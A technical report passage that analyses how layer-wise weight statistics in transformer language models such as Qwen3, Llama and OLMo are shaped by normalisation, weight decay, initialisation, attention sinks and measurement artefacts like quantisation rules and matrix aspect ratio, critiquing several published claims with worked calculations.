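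QK-Norm in Qwen3 makes each head's attention scores independent of the scale of its query and key matrices. Tripling all the query weights in layer 18 of Qwen3 14B would leave the model's next-token probabilities unchanged but raise the standard deviation of the eigenvalues in that layer ninefold. A peak there therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the layer attends more strongly or more selectively than its neighbours.

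The peak may still reflect the shape of the spectra. An analyst could test this by dividing the standard deviation of each head's eigenvalues by their mean, which cancels the scale, and then averaging over the layer. For a gamma distribution with shape $a$, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{a}$, so a peak that remained would mean that the heads there depend on fewer directions. Kurtosis and other scale-free statistics don't need this correction.

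Even scale-free statistics miss the learned gains, however. With QK-Norm and rotary encoding, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top\, \Gamma_Q\, R_{ij}\, \Gamma_K\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\text{rms}(q_i)\,\text{rms}(k_j)},$$

where $\Gamma_Q$ and $\Gamma_K$ are diagonal matrices of gains and $R_{ij}$ is the rotation for the two positions. The gains sit between the query and key weights, and the raw product $W_Q^\top W_K$ leaves them out. In a toy head with two dimensions, let both weight matrices be the identity, the query gains 2 and 0.5, and the key gains 1. The raw product has singular values 1 and 1 and a stable rank of 2. With the gains included, the singular values are 2 and 0.5 and the stable rank is 1.06.

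Gains also limit how sharp attention can be. If they all equal 1, a normalised query and key each have length $\sqrt{128}$, so the attention score stays between about −11.3 and 11.3 however large the weights are. Qwen3 stores one set of query gains and one set of key gains per layer and uses them for every head. An analysis that leaves out these gains therefore distorts all the heads in a layer in a related way, and averaging over heads doesn't remove the error. As with other norm gains, an analyst can multiply them into the matrices before the analysis.

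Other norm placements make other matrices scale-invariant:

| Model | Normalisation | Matrices whose overall size has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | pre-norm, no QK-Norm | none on its own |
| Qwen3-8B | pre-norm, QK-Norm per head | each head's query matrix, each key matrix |
| OLMo 2 7B | post-sublayer norm, QK-Norm per layer | a layer's query, key, value, attention-output, up-projection and down-projection matrices |

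In OLMo 2, the relative sizes of heads within a layer still matter, because the normalisation acts on all of them together. The gate matrix is missing from the last row because its output passes through a nonlinear function. A depth profile of matrix norms therefore gives useful information about behaviour in Llama 3 but almost none in OLMo 2.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested how normalisation changes the importance of weight size. In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples early but gets unseen examples right only much later. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime and recorded the total weight norm at which grokking normally happened. They then trained again, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. In a network without normalisation, the median time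 to grok rose from 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 27,925 steps at 1.3 times.

A one-layer attention model without LayerNorm was even more sensitive. It took 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm and 73,966 at 1.15 times. With LayerNorm, fixing the norm of any one group of weights changed the time by a factor of about two at most. The total norm at grokking also varied between training set-ups. Only the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the possible answers, kept a nearly constant norm, and it is the only matrix with no normalisation after it. These are tiny models trained on an artificial task, so the factors won't carry over to language models, but the cancellation that breaks the link between weight norm and training time is the same at any size.

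### The balance between updates and weight decay

Gradient steps and weight decay influence the size of a scale-invariant matrix, even though that size does not affect the loss. If the loss $L$ satisfies $L(cw) = L(w)$ for every $c > 0$, differentiating at $c = 1$ gives $w \cdot \nabla L = 0$, so the gradient is at right angles to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, a plain gradient step can only lengthen the weight vector. Weight decay shortens it, and training tends towards the length at which the two effects cancel.

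With learning rate $\eta$, decay coefficient $\lambda$ and an update $u_t$ from the gradient, one step of AdamW is

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,u_t.$$

If the updates are at right angles to the weights on average, the cross term vanishes, and

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert w_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u_t\rVert^2.$$

Setting the two lengths equal gives

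$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \frac{\eta\,\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lambda - \eta\lambda^2} \approx \frac{\eta\,\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lambda}.$$

AdamW divides each gradient by its typical size, so the entries of the update $u$ have a root mean square of about 1. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the mean squared weight is $0.0003/(2 \times 0.1) = 0.0015$, and the typical weight is $\sqrt{0.0015} \approx 0.039$. This is almost twice a common starting value of 0.02, and the calculation does not depend on the training text.

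Momentum complicates this a little because it spreads each gradient over many steps, which makes single steps smaller than 1 and successive steps similar in direction. Kosson and colleagues add up all of one gradient's contributions to later steps and get the same formula. They assume that noise dominates the updates, as in a random walk, but report that the predictions still hold well in real networks. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives a related result for AdamW, that the length of the gradient settles at about $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$ times the length of the weights when both are measured using Adam's own scaling. This ratio rises as the learning rate falls towards the end of a run.

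Trained models show the same dependence. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) finds that, at a fixed width, $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ largely sets the overall size of a matrix's singular values, while the shape of the spectrum stays nearly the same. Raising the learning rate and the decay in proportion leaves both almost unchanged. Scale-free statistics therefore depend less on these settings, but can still change with them. He et al. changed the power-law exponents of attention and feed-forward matrices by giving each matrix its own decay rate.

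For a depth profile, the balance has an unexpected implication. The formula contains nothing specific to a layer, so with the same settings everywhere AdamW should give every layer's query weights about the same typical size. Weight decay on its own predicts a flat profile and can't explain a peak in the middle of Qwen3. Something has to differ between layers, and there are at least two candidates:

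- **Consistent gradients.** If the gradients at some layers keep pointing the same way for many steps, their contributions add up instead of partly cancelling, and the weights there grow larger.
- **Alignment of queries and keys.** Suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each have singular values 3 and 1. If their strong directions inside the head coincide, the QK matrix has singular values 9 and 1. If each one's strong direction meets the other's weak one, both values are 3. The eigenvalues then have a standard deviation of 40 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the stored matrices are the same size.

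Either would be a trace of learning, but a different one from a layer that simply attends more strongly.

The optimiser can also affect how weight norms vary with depth. Kosson and colleagues find that, under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the norm at which a layer's weights settle grows as the fourth root of the gradients' mean squared size, adjusted for the size of the weights. A layer where that quantity is 16 times larger ends up with weights twice as large. Two models with the same design and data could therefore have weight norms that are level across layers when trained with AdamW, but that rise or fall with depth when trained with gradient descent.

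Some runs end before the weights reach this balance. The squared norm approaches it with a time constant of $1/(2\eta\lambda)$, about 16,700 steps for the settings above. When the learning rate has fallen to a tenth, the typical weight at balance drops to 0.012, but the time constant grows to 167,000 steps and the run usually ends first. The finished model's weights then reflect the middle of the learning-rate schedule more than its end.

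The formula does not fit the grokking experiments by Truong and colleagues. It predicts that a tenfold cut in weight decay makes the norm 3.2 times larger, but the norm at grokking rose only from about 49 to 63. A tenfold change in the learning rate hardly changed the norm. They trained on the whole dataset at every step, so there was little of the noise that the derivation relies on. They also measured the norm at the moment of grokking, when it may not have settled.

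### How pre-norm weakens later layers

The derivative of a pre-norm block is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(x + f(\text{Norm}(x))\big) = I + f'(\text{Norm}(x))\,\frac{\partial\,\text{Norm}(x)}{\partial x},$$

and the last factor shrinks as $x$ grows, which is why later layers come close to copying their input. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) calculates that each layer of an untrained pre-norm model adds a roughly constant amount of variance. Layer 2 then supplies about half of the total at that point, and layer 32 about 3%, even before training steepens the growth.

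The best evidence that norm placement causes the weakness comes from *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in norm placement, then removed one layer at a time and retested each model on simple science questions. In the pre-norm model, most layers after the first were expendable. In the post-norm model, the early layers were expendable and the later ones mattered.

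They then tried to fix pre-norm by multiplying the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, a method they call LayerNorm Scaling. The variance after the last layer reached about 25 instead of 175, and removing later layers harmed performance more than before. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 in the 130-million-parameter model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a one-billion-parameter model.

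Kim and colleagues compared norm placements at three model sizes, training each model on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds. At 3.2 billion parameters, the average loss was 3.11 with peri-norm, which also normalises each block's output, 3.20 with pre-norm and 4.43 with post-norm. The gains on the output norms started near 1 and changed gradually with depth as training went on. When they fixed these gains at 1, the later layers contributed less. The later layers of a peri-norm model therefore contribute partly through these gains, which are left out of statistics computed only on the large weight matrices.

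In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, LayerNorm Scaling also failed to help later layers and seemed to concentrate computation in earlier ones. *LayerRoPE* gives another reason to doubt that growth of the residual stream explains everything. It describes models of up to 512 layers, with the learning rate tuned for each method and depth. Peri-norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm kept improving up to 256. If growth were the only problem, the methods that limit it should have helped most in the deepest models.

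Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a pattern that gradual growth doesn't predict. Using ten maths problems, they measured the size of what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds to the stream, relative to the size of the stream. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the point of the drop, the layers switched from mostly erasing what the stream contained to mostly strengthening it.

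Steady growth should produce a steady decline, so the sudden drop probably involves something the model learned. The later layers also remained important for predicting the current token, although skipping them had little effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these layers refine a prediction that the earlier ones have assembled. A change halfway through does not easily explain the two peaks in Qwen3 32B, which are about 37% and 65% of the way through, although it would fit the peak near the middle of the 14B model.

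With pre-norm, the residual stream grows with depth, which could lead to larger output matrices in later layers. Weight decay works against this, as Csordás and colleagues point out, so how steeply weight norms change with depth depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture.

Second, when a layer barely changes the stream, the next layer receives almost the same input and might learn similar weights for that reason alone. Sun, Song and colleagues found that in nearly half of Qwen3-8B's layers, the hidden states differ in direction from those of the preceding layer by less than 0.2, on a scale where 1 means opposite. Similar inputs could therefore produce clusters of neighbouring layers like those Min and Wang found. However, Gemma 2 normalises block outputs as well, and Min and Wang found two clusters in its value matrices, as they did in Llama 3.1 8B's. Pre-norm is therefore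 unlikely to be the only cause.

### Starting weights that depend on depth

Many developers give the matrices that write to the residual stream smaller starting weights, to limit its growth. Some recipes divide by $\sqrt{2L}$, where $L$ is the total number of layers. Others divide by $\sqrt{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the layer's own position. The formulas look alike, but only the one that uses the layer's position builds a depth profile into the model before training. For a 32-layer model with a base standard deviation of 0.02, they give:

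| Recipe | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaled by total depth | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| scaled by layer index | 0.0141 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |

Scaling by total depth can still create a difference between kinds of matrix, because the output matrices start smaller than the query and key matrices in every layer.

According to Sun, Song and colleagues, the original OLMo code scales output projections by layer index and starts the input projections at $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$ in every layer. This initialisation could therefore create a slope across layers in the output matrices, but not directly in the QK spectra.

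The slope may not last. Before the balance with weight decay is reached, the expected squared weight after $t$ steps is

$$w_t^2 \approx w_0^2\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t} + \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}\big(1 - e^{-2\eta\lambda t}\big).$$

With the learning rate and decay used earlier, held constant for 10,000 steps, the weight scale rises from 0.0141 to 0.0280 in layer 1 and from 0.0025 to 0.0261 in layer 32. The difference between the layers shrinks from nearly sixfold to about 8%, and almost disappears after 100,000 steps. The calculation treats updates as random, so it doesn't rule out that the starting scale leads layers to different solutions. But it means that a strong trend with depth in the weights of a long-trained model needs another explanation. Index scaling also makes the output matrices shrink with depth, whereas *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*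 found that their norms grow.

Sun, Song and colleagues compared both scaling methods with plain pre-norm. Scaling by total depth lowered perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04 in the 130-million-parameter model and from 21.92 to 20.98 in the 250-million-parameter model. Index scaling gave 26.95 and 21.50, slightly worse than plain pre-norm in the smaller model but better in the larger. Scaling by total depth did not stop the variance of the later layers from growing during training. Its effect on the residual stream faded as the weights moved away from their starting values.

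### Attention sinks and massive activations

Some of the most visible patterns in the weights appear in only a few layers. An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention from many heads regardless of its meaning. A *massive activation* is an entry of the residual stream that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical entry. Massive activations occur in only a few of the stream's dimensions, usually on the same tokens as the sinks.

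Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two arise together. In Llama 2 7B, the process runs as follows:

1. The feed-forward block of the second layer writes enormous values into a few dimensions of the first token's vector.
2. The residual stream carries these values through nearly all the remaining layers, because other blocks add far too little to change them.
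3. In each layer, RMSNorm divides the vector by its size, which the enormous values dominate. The token then looks almost the same to every layer and in every text.
4. Many heads learn queries that match this constant vector and send spare attention to it.
5. The feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer writes values of the opposite sign, which cancel the originals.

If the norm in the third step receives a vector of 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1, the root mean square is about 15.7. Normalisation reduces the large entry to about 63.9 and the others to about 0.064, leaving almost nothing specific to the token.

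The first step leaves a clear trace in the weights. For the tokens concerned, the gated feed-forward block acts almost like a quadratic function, and its output in dimension $k$ is roughly

$$h^\top U_k\, h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\, W_{\text{up}}^{(i)\top},$$

where $W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}$ are the weights of hidden unit $i$. In Llama 2 7B, the norm of $U_k$ is exceptionally large only for the affected dimensions, and only in the blocks that create or cancel the massive activations. A statistic sensitive to extreme feed-forward weights might therefore single out those layers. They really do share a job, but it is one that pre-norm makes useful. In Qwen3 14B the corresponding blocks are in the seventh layer and the last, far from Darveshi's peak.

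Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one set of design choices at a time to find out which ones matter. The sink ratio below is roughly the share of heads that have a sink.

| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
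| Bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of a norm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate per channel, computed from the current token's vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate per channel, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Normalising block outputs removed most of the massive activations but did not affect the attention sinks, so massive activations are largely a product of the pre-norm architecture. Training without weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, so the training recipe also affects them.

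Attention sinks arise because a head's attention shares must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend to some token. The sinks nearly disappear when a gate computed from the current input can switch the head off, but a gate that can't respond to the input has little effect on them.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid gate that depends on the current token. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activations, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76. When they gated the value vectors instead, the activations fell to 125 but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. This is further evidence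 that attention sinks can exist without massive activations.

Sinks could also distort QK statistics. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens usually lie in only one or two of a head's dimensions, so a sink might appear in the spectrum as one unusually large singular value. If a head has 128 singular values of 1 and one of them grows to 10, the stable rank falls from 128 to 2.3, but the effective rank falls only to 116. Grouping by stable rank would put this head in a different class from its neighbours, while grouping by effective rank would hardly separate them.

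Models that gate only some of their layers can be used to test whether attention sinks shape the spectra. ZGCM-1 has output gates in its sliding-window layers but not in its global layers, the only ones where every position can still attend to the first token. If they do, the global layers should differ from the sliding-window layers much more in stable rank than in effective rank. Retraining the model with the same gates in its global layers should then shrink the difference, even though the attention layout stays the same.

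## Patterns produced by the measurement itself

A depth profile can also show a pattern that comes only from the calculation. Calculating the same statistic for matrices with no structure, or for different weights that compute the same function, is often enough to expose such an artefact. Ding's Weibull fits were an earlier example, because trimming and pooling alone changed the fitted shape. The recalculations below are new to this report.

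### A standing wave in unrelated layers

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, measured, among other things, how weights change from layer to layer in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers. If $W_l$ is the query matrix of layer $l$, for example, the change to the next layer is $\Delta_l = W_{l+1} - W_l$. Wietrzykowski correlated each change with the following one, entry by entry. Across all seven kinds of matrix, the average correlation ranged only from −0.497 for the keys to −0.505 for the values and attention outputs. Wietrzykowski concluded that the weights "form a standing wave in layer space", with each layer partly undoing the previous one's work, and suggested that residual connections cause this.

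Layers that have nothing to do with one another give the same number. Suppose that the entries of different layers are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$. The middle layer $W_{l+1}$ appears in both changes, with a plus sign in the first and a minus sign in the second, so

$$\text{Cov}(\Delta_l, \Delta_{l+1}) = \text{Cov}(W_{l+1} - W_l,\; W_{l+2} - W_{l+1}) = -\sigma^2.$$

Each change has variance $2\sigma^2$, and the correlation is $-\sigma^2/2\sigma^2 = -\tfrac12$.

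The layers don't have to be independent. If every pair of layers has the same correlation $\rho$, the covariance becomes $-(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ and the variance $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The ratio is still $-\tfrac12$ for any $\rho$ below 1. More generally, let $\rho_1$ be the correlation between neighbouring layers and $\rho_2$ the correlation between layers two apart. Then

$$\text{Corr}(\Delta_l, \Delta_{l+1}) = -\frac12 + \frac{\rho_1 - \rho_2}{2(1-\rho_1)}.$$

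A real wave that repeated every two layers would make layers two apart more alike than neighbours and push the correlation towards −1. A smooth drift across depth would push it towards +1. Values so close to −0.5 are therefore evidence against both. The remaining difference of 0.005 could arise without a wave, since independent layers would average −0.506 over the 28 pairs of changes if the first and last layers had half the variance of the others.

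Wietrzykowski also mapped the importance of each layer by replacing its weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. The test was perplexity on ten English sentences, which was 22.60 for the intact model. In a separate experiment on 13 of the layers, Wietrzykowski added random noise with half the standard deviation of the layer's weights. These are the results for some of them:

| Layer | Change in perplexity after averaging neighbours | Perplexity after adding noise |
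|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 38.6 |
| 1 | +2,737% | 54.7 |
| 10 | +9,871% | 58.7 |
| 11 | +63,419% | 4,323 |
| 14 | +5.0% | 19.4 |
| 17 | −0.6% | 18.5 |
| 24 | +115% | 26.8 |
| 29 | 0.0% | 1,289 |

Layer 11 stands out in both experiments, which is good evidence that the model is unusually sensitive to changes in that layer's weights. The zeros for layers 0 and 29 probably mean that the procedure left these layers unchanged, because each has only one neighbour and so the averaging formula doesn't apply. Wietrzykowski classes both as redundant, even though noise in layer 29 did more damage than noise in any other tested layer except layer 11.

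For the remaining layers, averaging puts the wrong weights in a layer instead of simply removing it. The average of two unrelated matrices is about 71% as large as either one and doesn't resemble the layer it replaces. The map therefore measures how much harm the wrong weights do, which could be large even in a layer that normally contributes little. No experiment tested reasoning, so there is no separate evidence for labels such as "deep reasoning" and "model brain", which Wietrzykowski gives to layers 10 and 11.

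Wietrzykowski calls layers 14 and 17 "anti-layers" because the model did better with noise in them than without it. But noise in layer 5 also lowered perplexity, to 21.2, and averaging layer 14 made the model slightly worse. When Wietrzykowski briefly retrained single layers after adding noise, layers 23, 24 and 27 also ended below the intact model's perplexity. The test used only ten sentences, so a drop of a few points means very little. Layer 11, by contrast, still had a perplexity of 175.9 after 200 steps of retraining.

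Wietrzykowski tried to predict a layer's weights from its position by fitting a smooth curve, with linear, squared, sine and cosine terms, to the earlier layers. On average, the predictions explained 91% of the variance in the feed-forward gate matrices and 82% in the query matrices, but they did worse than a constant guess for the value matrices. Replacing one layer with its predicted weights raised perplexity to 26.22, and replacing nine or more raised it above 100,000.

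Wietrzykowski attributes this collapse to errors that build up from layer to layer. That may well be right, but the 91% also needs scrutiny. If all layers are equally correlated, a linear forecast from earlier layers can't be expected to explain a larger share of the variance than $\rho$. A figure of 91% would then mean that the gate matrices are nearly identical, with a small part specific to each layer. The correlation of −0.5 can't be used to test this, because it is the same for every $\rho$, and Wietrzykowski doesn't report how similar pairs of layers are. If the matrices do share that much, the forecast mostly reproduces what they have in common and omits what distinguishes each layer, which is presumably what the layer needs to perform its own function.

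Scaling down all nine "redundant" layers together was also destructive. Multiplying their weights by 0.9 raised perplexity only to 26.95, but multiplying by 0.7 raised it to 928, and setting them to zero raised it to about 15.5 million. The nine include layers 0 and 29, and losing those two could account for much of the damage.

Wietrzykowski used the map to design a 12-layer model with 9.57 million parameters and trained it in stages, starting with the supposed core. Its validation loss was 0.127, compared with 0.599 for the same architecture when all layers trained together for the same number of steps. This supports training in stages, at least for a tiny model on a small dataset, but not the map itself, because both models had the same design and Wietrzykowski never tried the same stages with other layers as the core.

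### Three phases from a storage rule

Developers often shrink a model by *quantisation*, storing its weights with fewer bits. In llama.cpp, a popular program for this, the Q4_K_M preset stores most matrices at about 4 bits per weight and some at about 6. *GGUF Quantizer Independently Fingerprints the Universal Depth Layout*, a July 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, examined which layers got the extra bits in three models.

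The post compares the files with a pattern that Elie Bakouch, a researcher at Prime Intellect, had described earlier that month. Bakouch used the activations of 38 models to divide depth into three phases, with boundaries at 46.5% and 64.1% of the way through. In two of the three files, the middle phase had the smallest share of 6-bit matrices, and in the third file it tied with the last phase. The post treats this as independent confirmation from the weights, since llama.cpp supposedly chooses each matrix's precision by the error that rounding causes in it.

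The code doesn't work that way. A copy of the source file, llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, which a user uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the rule. Under Q4_K_M, the value and down-projection matrices of layer $i$ in an ordinary model with $n$ layers get 6 bits if

$$i < \lfloor n/8 \rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad i \ge \lfloor 7n/8 \rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad (i - \lfloor n/8 \rfloor) \bmod 3 = 2,$$

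where $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ means rounding down. The only inputs are the layer's number and the number of layers. The code makes exceptions for some designs, such as Falcon and models with eight experts, but these don't depend on the weights either.

For Qwen3-8B, $n$ is 36, so the two thresholds are 4 and 31. The rule selects layers 0 to 3, every third layer from 6 to 30, and layers 31 to 35. The post defines depth as $i/(n-1)$, which puts layers 0 to 16 in the first phase, 17 to 22 in the second and 23 to 35 in the third. The selected layers in each are:

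- 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, or 8 of 17;
- 18 and 21, or 2 of 6;
- 24, 27, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34 and 35, or 8 of 13.

These are exactly the counts in the post. The same calculation works for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and thresholds of 4 and 28. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers, the result depends on the order in which the program handles the matrices:

| Model | Where the counts come from | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
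|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | post, and the rule | 8/17 | 2/6 | 8/13 |
| Llama-3-8B | post, and the rule | 7/15 | 2/5 | 7/12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | post | 8/13 | 2/5 | 4/10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | rule, layers in numerical order | 6/13 | 2/5 | 6/10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | rule, layers in alphabetical order | 8/13 | 2/5 | 4/10 |

Order matters because, for models without experts, the program counts matrices as it reaches them instead of taking the layer number from the name. In alphabetical order, layer 10 comes straight after layer 1, and layer 2 comes after layer 19. The rule would then give extra bits to layers 0, 1, 5 to 10, 13, 16, 19, 21, 24 and 27, which matches the post's counts. The alphabetical processing order is inferred from those counts, but anyone with the file could check it by listing the layers.

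Hard rules produce both the higher precision of some final layers and the dip in the middle. The post acknowledges the rules for the final layers but treats the dip as safer evidence because, it claims, no rule enforces it. The rule upgrades one layer in three in the middle of any model, while the first and last phases also contain the fully upgraded ends. A 36-layer model with random weights would produce the same counts as Qwen3-8B, so adding Llama as a model from an unrelated developer provides no further evidence.

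Bakouch's phases may still be real, since they came from running the models. The storage rule may also have some basis in how models behave. A 2023 change to llama.cpp, *Quantization imrovements for k_quants*, gave extra bits to two kinds of matrix in the first two layers. For one 4-bit preset, this lowered Llama 2's perplexity from 6.0041 to 5.9138 and added about 1% to the file size. This suggests that early layers benefit from extra precision, but the comparison doesn't show that they benefit more than other layers would. At most, the rule reflects what developers learned from earlier models, so applying it to a new model reveals nothing about that model.

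The mistake could have practical consequences, because the post describes plans to store the middle phase's attention cache at 4 bits, which in Qwen3-8B means layers 16 to 22. The post reports output identical to full precision, but that result came from a version that did not yet contain the 4-bit code. It would be better to choose the layers by measuring the loss from compressing each layer's cache.

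### The shape of the matrix

Differences in shape can make equally random matrices look different. For a random $m \times n$ matrix with $m \ge n$ and entries of standard deviation $s$, dividing the singular values by $s\sqrt m$ puts the Marchenko–Pastur edges at $1 \pm \sqrt{n/m}$. (Swapping rows and columns doesn't change the singular values.) The scaled values therefore range from 0 to 2 in a square matrix, but only from 0.5 to 1.5 in a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix.

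Llama 3 8B contains both shapes in every layer, because its 32 query heads need a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and its 8 key heads a 1,024 by 4,096 one. If both held nothing but random numbers, the usual statistics would still separate them:

| Statistic of a random matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,024 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled singular values | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Stable rank | 1,024 | 455 |
| Stable rank as a share of the maximum | 25% | 44% |
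| Hill estimate of $\alpha$, upper half of the eigenvalues | about 2.1 | about 3.5 |

By the usual reading of $\alpha$, the key matrix would look much less trained than the query matrix even before training began. This affects a result from He and colleagues, who found heavier tails in the query and key matrices of Llama-2-13B than in its feed-forward matrices. The query and key matrices in that model are square, while the feed-forward matrices are 2.7 times as long in one direction as in the other. This difference in shape alone pushes the exponents in the direction they found. Learning may still contribute to the size of the gap, but a comparison of raw exponents can't show how much.

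Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, demonstrated the problem in two untrained image classifiers, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. Every layer of an untrained network is equally untrained, yet the standard method gave some layers much higher exponents than others. When they widened the networks, the exponent of the final layer rose too. Their correction, FARMS, works as follows:

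1. Choose one ratio of height to width for the whole analysis, usually 1.
2. Slide a window of that shape over each weight matrix and cut out several submatrices, which may overlap.
3. Compute the eigenvalues for each submatrix.
4. Merge the eigenvalues from all the windows into one list and estimate $\alpha$ from it.

With FARMS, the exponents of the untrained layers were nearly equal, and widening the network no longer changed the final layer's exponent.

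Hu and colleagues also tested whether the corrected exponents improve AlphaPruning, a method that deletes more weights from layers with lighter tails. With 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights deleted by one standard technique, perplexity was 96.02 with the original exponents and 79.42 with the corrected ones. The correction helped in nearly all their tests on the first two Llama generations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it improved results in four of eight settings and made them slightly or moderately worse in the other four.

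These pruning results are weaker evidence about shape than they seem. Every layer of LLaMA-7B has the same set of matrix shapes, so shape alone can't make one layer look worse trained than another. AlphaPruning sets its deletion rates layer by layer, so the gain may come from some other effect of using submatrices, such as a less noisy estimate. The 79.42 result is also the best of 16 combinations of window size and number of windows. The others ranged up to 99.23, and three combinations with small windows did little or no better than the original method.

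This may be because the small windows FARMS uses to remove the effect of shape can also hide weak structure. Suppose a matrix has one learned direction spread evenly over all its entries. Halving the height and width halves that direction's singular value, but lowers the upper edge of the random range only by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A direction 30% above that edge in the full matrix would fall below it in the window.

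The correction matters only when shapes differ. Comparing the query matrices of all 32 layers in Llama 3 8B doesn't require it. Three kinds of comparison do:

- **Different matrices in one layer**, such as queries and keys under grouped-query attention, or attention and feed-forward weights.
- **Layers with different designs.** Trinity Large, for example, has both ordinary and expert feed-forward blocks. Models that mix full and linear attention can have different projection sizes in the two kinds of layer.
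- **Layers with deliberately different widths.** In the 12-layer model that Wietrzykowski designed, the feed-forward blocks are one, two or four times as wide as the residual stream, depending on the layer's supposed importance. A profile of their exponents would partly recover the widths that Wietrzykowski had chosen.

### Different weights, same attention

In a plain attention head, as noted at the start, opposite changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ cancel in their product. Take a head with two dimensions, and compare

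$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{with}\qquad W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix},\; W_K' = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both pairs of query and key matrices have the identity matrix as their product, so the two heads compute the same attention scores for any input. The first query matrix has singular values 1 and 1 and a stable rank of 2. The second has singular values 4 and 0.25 and a stable rank of 1.004. A grouping based on query matrices would put two heads with identical attention scores at opposite ends of the scale.

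In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that any quantity that changes when the weights are rewritten without changing the model's function describes how the model is written down, not what it computes. The exponents of He and colleagues and the outlier counts of Dewage and colleagues are subject to this problem where they concern query and key matrices separately. Darveshi's classifications avoid it because they use the product.

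Rotary position encoding rules out most of these rewritings. With its distance-dependent rotation $\Theta$ between the two matrices, a change $R$ to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys preserve the scores only if

$$R^\top\, \Theta\, R^{-\top} = \Theta \quad\text{at every distance.}$$

The example above fails. At a distance where the encoding makes a quarter turn,

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-16\\\tfrac1{16}&0\end{pmatrix},$$

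so one part of the score becomes 16 times larger and another 16 times smaller.

*GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that a rotation of the queries and keys must stay inside the pairs of dimensions that the encoding turns, which leaves one free angle for each pair. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) works out the full set of permitted changes, which also lets each pair have its own scale. Within a pair, the permitted matrices have the form

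$$R = \begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{pmatrix},$$

which rotates by some angle and stretches both dimensions by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. A head with 128 dimensions has 16,384 free numbers in $R$ without rotary encoding, and 128 with it.

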